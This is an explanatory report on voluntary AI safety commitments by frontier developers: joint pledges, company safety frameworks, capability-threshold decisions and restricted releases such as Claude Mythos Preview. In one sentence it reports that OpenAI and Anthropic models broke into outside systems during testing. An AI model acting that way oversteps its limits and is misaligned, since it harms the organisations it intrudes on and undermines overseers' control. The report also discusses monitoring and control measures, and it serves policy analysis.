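# Voluntary AI safety commitments by developers, and their limits as safeguards

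## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a safeguard that an AI company announces or adopts without being legally required to. Most companies that make these commitments are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, called frontier models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, frontier developers have made promises about testing, security and public reporting, and in a few cases they have limited which customers may use a model. Companies have made several of these promises at events hosted by governments, and presidents have announced some of them, but none of the joint commitments includes a penalty for companies that break them.

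What counts as voluntary changes over time. In 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which several of them had already been doing by choice. Companies still decide much of what goes into their frameworks.

### From training to release

Commitments usually apply to a particular stage in a model's life, such as training or release. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, so a company that wants to control who uses its model has to keep them from leaking. Some companies instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and the company cannot take back.

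A developer's staff normally use a new model before anyone else does. This internal use includes testing, research and ordinary work such as writing code, and it can go on for months before customers hear of the model. If the company then sells access, it can choose general release, which opens the model to any customer who accepts the standard terms, or restricted access, which limits the model or some of its abilities to users the company has approved.

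Unless a developer publishes a model's weights, the model stays on servers the developer controls, and customers send their requests there. This lets the developer run a misuse classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks or redirects the dangerous ones. For example, it might stop a request for help culturing a pathogen before it reaches the model. Someone running a stolen or downloaded copy of the weights can leave the classifier out.

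With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Readers should treat it as the developer's assessment of its own product.

### Pledges, frameworks and single decisions

Voluntary measures come in three kinds. In a joint pledge, several companies sign the same text, usually at a government's invitation. The standard example is the set of commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The wording tends to be general because competitors with different products all have to agree to it.

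A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A framework can be far more specific than a pledge, even specifying how dangerous a model's abilities must be before stronger safeguards apply, but the company can change it.

The third kind is a single decision about a single model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to offer Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to the general public. By early June, according to Fortune (2026), the company had given access only to a small group of trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, and was adding another 150 organisations. Such a decision immediately affects who can use the model, whereas a pledge or a framework does so only if somebody acts on it.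 However, it does not commit the company to restricting its next model.

Developers were holding models back before any of the pledges existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but declined to publish the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a much smaller version immediately, two intermediate ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. OpenAI staged its release by model size and could not recall the weights once they were published, whereas Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos by user and can still cut a user off.

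### What a promise is about, and who would notice a breach

Voluntary commitments also differ in whether they cover a company's conduct, its disclosures, or the process it follows. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet that accompanied the 2023 pledges, contains examples of each. Breaches of some would be much harder to detect than breaches of others.

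The companies promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Anyone can see when a company releases a model without a report, but it is much harder to tell whether a published report leaves out an awkward result.

The conduct promise in the same document concerns model weights. The companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, and to release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. Outsiders can see almost none of this. A thief who copies the weights has no reason to announce it, and the company may not know about the theft. Other promises about conduct are easy to check, however. If a company says it will keep a model from general release and then includes the model on its public price list, every customer can see the breach.

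Promises about process fall somewhere in between. The seven companies committed to internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. An outside tester at least knows whether the company invited it to test. But the fact sheet sets no minimum length or scope for the testing and no result that should stop a release, so a company could run a hurried test and still keep the promise as written.

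Loosely worded commitments are easy to keep. Almost any spending satisfies a promise to invest in security, and it is hard to see how a company could break the 2023 promise to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. A company may therefore appear to have a good compliance record partly because its commitments required little.

### The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024

At the White House on 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. Besides the promises on testing, model weights and public reporting, the seven companies agreed to share information on risks with one another, governments and researchers, to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, and to prioritise research on societal risks such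 as bias and loss of privacy.

Eight more companies joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and points out that there was no punishment for failing to follow through. (Researchers who later graded the signatories found uneven records.)

The Biden administration presented the pledges as a first step, with an executive order and bipartisan legislation to follow. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress passed no general AI statute during Biden's term.

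Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul. The list of signatories was more international than the American one and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each company's central promise was to publish its own safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

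In the text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), signatories commit to assessing and monitoring whether their safeguards are adequate, and to adding more as needed to keep risks below thresholds defined in advance. They also commit to assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to this work, and to being "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments. The companies set the thresholds themselves, though they may take advice. They can also withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive material to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company initially judges that balance itself.

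The Seoul commitments went further than the 2023 White House pledges in one respect. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The White House pledges described precautions to take before release but did not cover cases where those precautions failed.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of 29 September 2026 subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Accord therefore concerns the frontier models that companies train and deploy now, not only future machines far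 beyond human ability.

Trump signed the Accord with executives of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives among those who came to the meeting but did not sign. All three of their companies had joined the 2023 pledges.

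Each company that signed undertakes to put four layers of controls and audits in place. The wording, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, comes to this:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
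2. **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority verify that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes what is wrong.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses the same question from outside.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

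The clause about hacking followed recent incidents. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing that summer, and that some of the affected organisations never noticed.

Banks and listed companies have long used this layered arrangement, and the reasoning applies well enough to AI developers. The managers who want to ship a product should not be the only people who judge whether it is ready. National Law Review describes the board committee as particularly valuable because a company can have strong financial reasons to release a model quickly while its own tests still show unresolved risks. Through the committee, those risks can reach directors who oversee management.

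One weakness of this arrangement is that the internal team and the outside auditor both examine whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If its controls are modest, an honest auditor can still report that they work perfectly. In 2023 the companies had promised tests of the models themselves. The Accord's auditors instead inspect the company's systems for monitoring its models, which is useful but may reveal less about how dangerous a given model is.

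The Accord also lacks most of what would make it enforceable. It has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. According to National Law Review, it does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, or what a board committee must do when it hears of a serious problem. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor and does not have to publish the results, so the public may get only the company's statement that it passed. All four layers are promises about process, and without a duty to publish, outsiders have few ways to check whether a company has kept them.

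Some of this is excusable in a one-page document. National Law Review reasonably argues that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules, which could soon be outdated. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The Biden White House had also expected law to follow its pledges.

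Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Any legal effect would be indirect. Arnold & Porter expect that such voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A company that misleads the public about its safeguards might also face action by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

The first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December 2026 between members of the administration's AI task force and representatives of the signatories. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls into effect. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls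 by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on the board committee was weaker, saying only that they "will aim" to have one meet by the end of January to review compliance. Semafor's account of the meeting, partly reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still described the Accord as "nonbinding".

Dates make a promise easier to check. By New Year, it should be possible to find out whether each of the six companies has an auditor. The order is awkward, however, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might apply. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news item on the same meeting, reports that the signatories plan to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they also stressed the need to develop standards for the audits. If that happens, the companies being audited will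 have a large part in deciding what the auditors look for.

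## What do the companies' own safety frameworks commit them to?

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, and these documents contain the most detailed promises that frontier developers make about dangerous models. Their core is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Setting the threshold in advance is attractive because the decision becomes much harder once a model is ready to sell and a rival may be about to release its own.

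### From a named harm to a release decision

Take biological weapons, which all the large developers' frameworks cover. In outline, the company goes through six steps:

1. It names the harm, for example an amateur making a biological weapon with a model's help.
2. It defines the capability threshold, which means deciding how much help would be too much, and for whom. "Dangerous in biology" is too vague to use. "Significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree" is at least something a tester can work with.
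3. It tests the model. Testers might set it laboratory problems, or compare how well people plan a task with and without it. They have to push hard, because a model that does badly in a careless test may do much better for a determined user.
4. Somebody judges whether the results put the model over the threshold. Nobody builds a weapon to find out, so this is always an inference from substitute tasks.
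5. If the model is over, the company applies the matching safeguards, such as misuse classifiers and tighter security around the weights.
6. The company decides whether to release the model, restrict it or wait.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an older edition from May 2025, set out a strict form of the rule. Anthropic could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed one and Anthropic had already put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that it did not need still stronger ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first edition the company also promised to pause development if it could not get the safeguards ready in time. Anthropic gave up that pledge in February 2026.

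The current rule is looser. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two lists of safeguards for each threshold. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second, usually much more demanding, contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a careful developer that stops alone may just let careless ones set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but some of the strongest safeguards in the document are only recommendations as a result, and a reader who mistakes the second list for promises will overestimate what Anthropic has committed to.

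### How the five frameworks compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the older if-then pattern more closely. Its second version, published in April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI must secure a model that reaches High before deploying it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to deal with its legal duties, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

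Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The terms below come from the editions named in the first column, and Google, Meta and xAI may have changed theirs since 2025.

| Company and edition | Harms covered | Thresholds | What reaching one triggers | Who decides | Room to change or waive the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; runaway speed of AI research | Two for weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | A company plan for each threshold, plus stricter measures recommended to the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | The board can amend the policy after consulting the trust; some duties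 to delay depend on rivals |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | High and Critical for each | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | Management, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
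| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, in an exploratory form | "Critical capability levels" for each | A written case that the risk is acceptable before release, and stronger security for the weights | Internal governance bodies | Google may revise it, and its adoption of the measures may depend on the rest of the field |
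| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical, according to how far a model helps someone carry out a listed catastrophe | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: development stops | Senior leaders | Meta may revise it; only help beyond what existing tools offer counts |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse; loss of control | Measured behaviour, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests in a test | Safeguards that bring the behaviour within the limit | Company staff responsible for each risk | xAI may revise it |

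The frameworks have gaps in coverage. Google has a threshold for manipulation, but OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its 2025 revision (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A model that is exceptionally good at producing propaganda could therefore reach a threshold at Google but not at OpenAI.

Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for hacking, even though the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. This is the most prominent restriction any developer has imposed, and a reader could not have predicted it from the policy's thresholds alone. Anthropic made the decision separately, using the freedom it has kept to do more than the policy requires.

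xAI took a different approach from the others by setting limits on what a finished model does. A limit of 1 forbidden answer in 20 is refreshingly easy to check. It reveals little, though, about what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards, and the limit depends on which forbidden requests xAI puts in the test. For honesty, the 2025 edition set the bar at lying less than half the time on a standard benchmark, which is not much to ask.

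Meta's rules required it to stop developing any model it rated critical, which made them look the most drastic. But Meta gave that rating only to models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might be rated lower because equally dangerous tools already existed.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the first of its two weapons thresholds, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2.

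CB-1 concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team would normally also need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to get from designing a new weapon to using it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place.

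The CB-1 finding obliged Anthropic to keep up a package of protections called ASL-3 (the letters stand for "AI Safety Level"). The package includes:

- misuse classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for this purpose
- controls on which trusted users can have exemptions from those classifiers
- continual attempts to defeat the safeguards, by its own testers and by outsiders it pays for each weakness they find
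- security measures to protect the weights

Anthropic already had to maintain these protections for earlier models, so the finding on Opus 5.5 required little that was new. In May 2025, about a week before first putting the ASL-3 security standard into effect, Anthropic removed the requirement that the protections withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk.

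If the answer on CB-2 had been yes, Anthropic would have had to extend protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to them. None of these requirements would have stopped the release. The industry-wide recommendation for CB-2 goes much further and would probably mean securing the weights against most hacking operations by leading states, a step Anthropic has not promised to take alone.

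So less depended on the CB-2 judgement than the word "threshold" suggests. It was also the harder judgement to make, because no test directly shows whether a model can replace one of the world's few hundred experts across an entire weapons project. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition in May, four months before applying it to Opus 5.5, and explained the change only as a better match for the threat that concerns it (Anthropic, 2026). The revision may well have been an improvement, but Anthropic wrote the definition, chose the tests and marked them itself.

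Anthropic has often treated models as CB-1 without settling whether they meet the threshold. When it first activated the ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed them, only that it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI did much the same two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. This precautionary classification is probably the best practice the frameworks have produced, because it puts safeguards in place before there is proof that they are needed. But it also makes the labels less clear to the public, since "treated as CB-1" may describe a model that is plainly dangerous or one whose developer could not rule out the danger.

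### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI faced a more consequential decision over GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches the far higher Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

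On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

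The Critical designation obliged OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development, since a model that can break into hardened systems may do damage or be stolen before any customer uses it. The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards and security would be adequate for a Critical model.

This is one of the few places in any framework where a finding directly requires work to stop. However, OpenAI would write the standard for resuming work, and its own management would judge whether Astra met it. During August the company paused part of its training and reported that it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had responded quickly, but they could not tell from its posts whether the new safeguards were adequate or merely better than the old ones.

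The "Critical" designation also did not forbid OpenAI to sell Astra. Under the 2025 framework, that level requires safeguards while a model is being developed as well as when it is released. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, with its most powerful cyber features reserved for approved users.

Twenty-five days before the formal designation, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the threshold. It could have said nothing until it was certain, and it deserves some credit for speaking early. But when a framework's duties depend on a model reaching a threshold, the company is left to decide how to treat a model that may have reached it, and nearly every difficult case will begin with that uncertainty.

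The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the definition of the High level for cybersecurity vague. It objected that the definition depended on "automating" attacks, when a model might help human hackers enormously well before it automated anything. It also said it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide, and that the Critical level sounded extremely high. OpenAI announced a model at the Critical level less than a year and a half after publishing the definition.

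### When is AI research twice as fast?

Vague wording is only part of the problem. Anthropic has tried hard to define its threshold for automated research and development precisely, but has still had great difficulty deciding whether its models have crossed it.

The fear behind this threshold is that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems until every other danger arrives faster than anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the normal rate.

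Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double speed would have to increase its effective scale roughly 81-fold in a single year.

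Anthropic compares the current pace with the rate it would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to research, and with the fastest rate it had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI did contribute. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

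The first comparison requires estimating how much progress AI research would have made in a recent year without AI's help. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold had come to require more subjective judgements than it would like. It reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

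When Anthropic applied the test in its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the episode, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

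In a second study, covering the period up to October, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the margin of error as 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The rule required a yes or no answer, but the evidence was close enough to the threshold that people could reasonably disagree.

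On 2 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a further amendment to the prospectus, it stated that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

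The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it "observes or expects". Acting on expectations makes sense, since the research behind an acceleration is already over by the time benchmark scores prove it. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Zinner points out that the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them.

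Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to completing ambitious research projects on security and to systematically testing how its models tend to behave. It must also keep logs of all critical AI development inside the company and analyse them for bad behaviour by staff and AI systems. It must report on all of this, subject to outside review. The plan contains no pause, and Anthropic decides when each part is complete.

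Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, the outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, based on a comparison of its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. A specific, demanding goal with a deadline is much better than a promise to invest in testing, but Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) takes self-assessment a step further by including a review of one of the company's risk assessments by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

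It is also unclear what the November determination triggers. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic based its determination on a trend and on future models. Whether any existing model counts as highly capable is therefore open to interpretation, and the policy leaves that interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee. According to the filing, as quoted by Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

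### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's remaining promises to slow down also depend on the phrase "highly capable". If the company has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures and its own are worse. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything.

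These conditions are hard to satisfy. Frontier developers keep their unreleased models secret, so there will rarely be clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds and will have to use its judgement. In an ordinary close race, where several companies are near the front and at least one is careless, neither duty to delay applies.

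In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, determine that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would at least make the change visible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the other conditions were met.

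Both clauses respond to a real problem, since one company's restraint does little good if a competitor sells the same capability. But they also make a company's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor. Anthropic limits the use of this argument by requiring extra approval when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk others already create. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve such a decision alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve it.

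## How does a company restrict access to a model?

A company can withhold a whole model from the public, or release it with some capabilities restricted. Anthropic took the first approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and switched to the second in June. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company had to decide for itself what to restrict and for whom, and it changed the restrictions several times before the end of the year.

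### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, or a zero-day if the software's developers do not know about it. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Until recently, few people had the skill to find serious zero-days and write exploits for them.

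In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, many of them critical. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them, and wrote many of the exploits, without human guidance. Anthropic described three cases that the software's maintainers had already repaired:

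- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.
- In FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to process video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw. Automated testing tools had hit the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.
- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

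Outsiders can examine these three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it had in April. This was a sensible way to handle unfixed flaws, though readers had to take the total on trust for the time being.

The same search for software flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal attack it, so it matters a great deal who searches first. In the system card, Anthropic said it decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less dangerous model.

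In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts this with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, which came from a general worry about effects the company could not foresee. Anthropic could point to a specific danger and, in the three repaired cases, to evidence.

The public had already heard of the model by then. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft blog post about Mythos had leaked through human error and a misconfigured publishing system. The leak was awkward because the scheme relies on the company's own security.

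### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations for defensive work and called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

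Partners could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) going into the model and $125 per million coming out. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and what its partners had fixed.

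The company chose its partners based on how software spreads. If Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a few dozen organisations can protect a very large number of users.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The expansion added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Many of the new organisations maintain code that others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

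Anthropic has offered about 200 groups access to its Mythos model but declined to name the latest 150, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the new groups include NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the newspaper's list of countries, by way of TechCrunch. The list includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all on good terms with the United States.

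Choosing partners by the damage an attack on them could do is reasonable, but it favours large organisations, and in the early months Anthropic had little formal procedure for it. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing scheme. Others spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access while the company was still working on a formal programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations that Anthropic turned down or never considered had no published criteria to cite.

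The number of partners was also small compared with the need. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the partners in June made up about one in a thousand of them.

### One model under two names

A week after the expansion, on 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with misuse classifiers, and gave Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the American government.

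If the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the user gets a response from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, along with a notice of the switch. An approved user who sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets an answer from that model if the request falls in an area where Anthropic has lifted the safeguards.

With this fallback, a programmer whose harmless question trips the classifier still gets a competent answer instead of a refusal. False alarms therefore do less harm, so the company can set the classifiers cautiously. Anthropic did so, and accepted that they would flag some legitimate security work. It reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers everyone who uses Fable 5. People who work in security or biology will have triggered the classifiers far more often.

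The classifiers covered three areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** They were meant to stop the writing of exploits and also the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving through its network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests in these fields to Opus 4.8.
- **Distillation.** This means using one model's answers to train another. A rival could copy some of Fable 5's abilities in this way and release them without the safeguards.

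Anthropic gave two reasons for the broad block on biology. It was worried about well-resourced people seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

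On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June, it said its own safeguards were strong enough. It had been improving them for months, so the decision was less sudden than it appears. But it had not published a standard that outsiders could have used to predict or dispute the decision.

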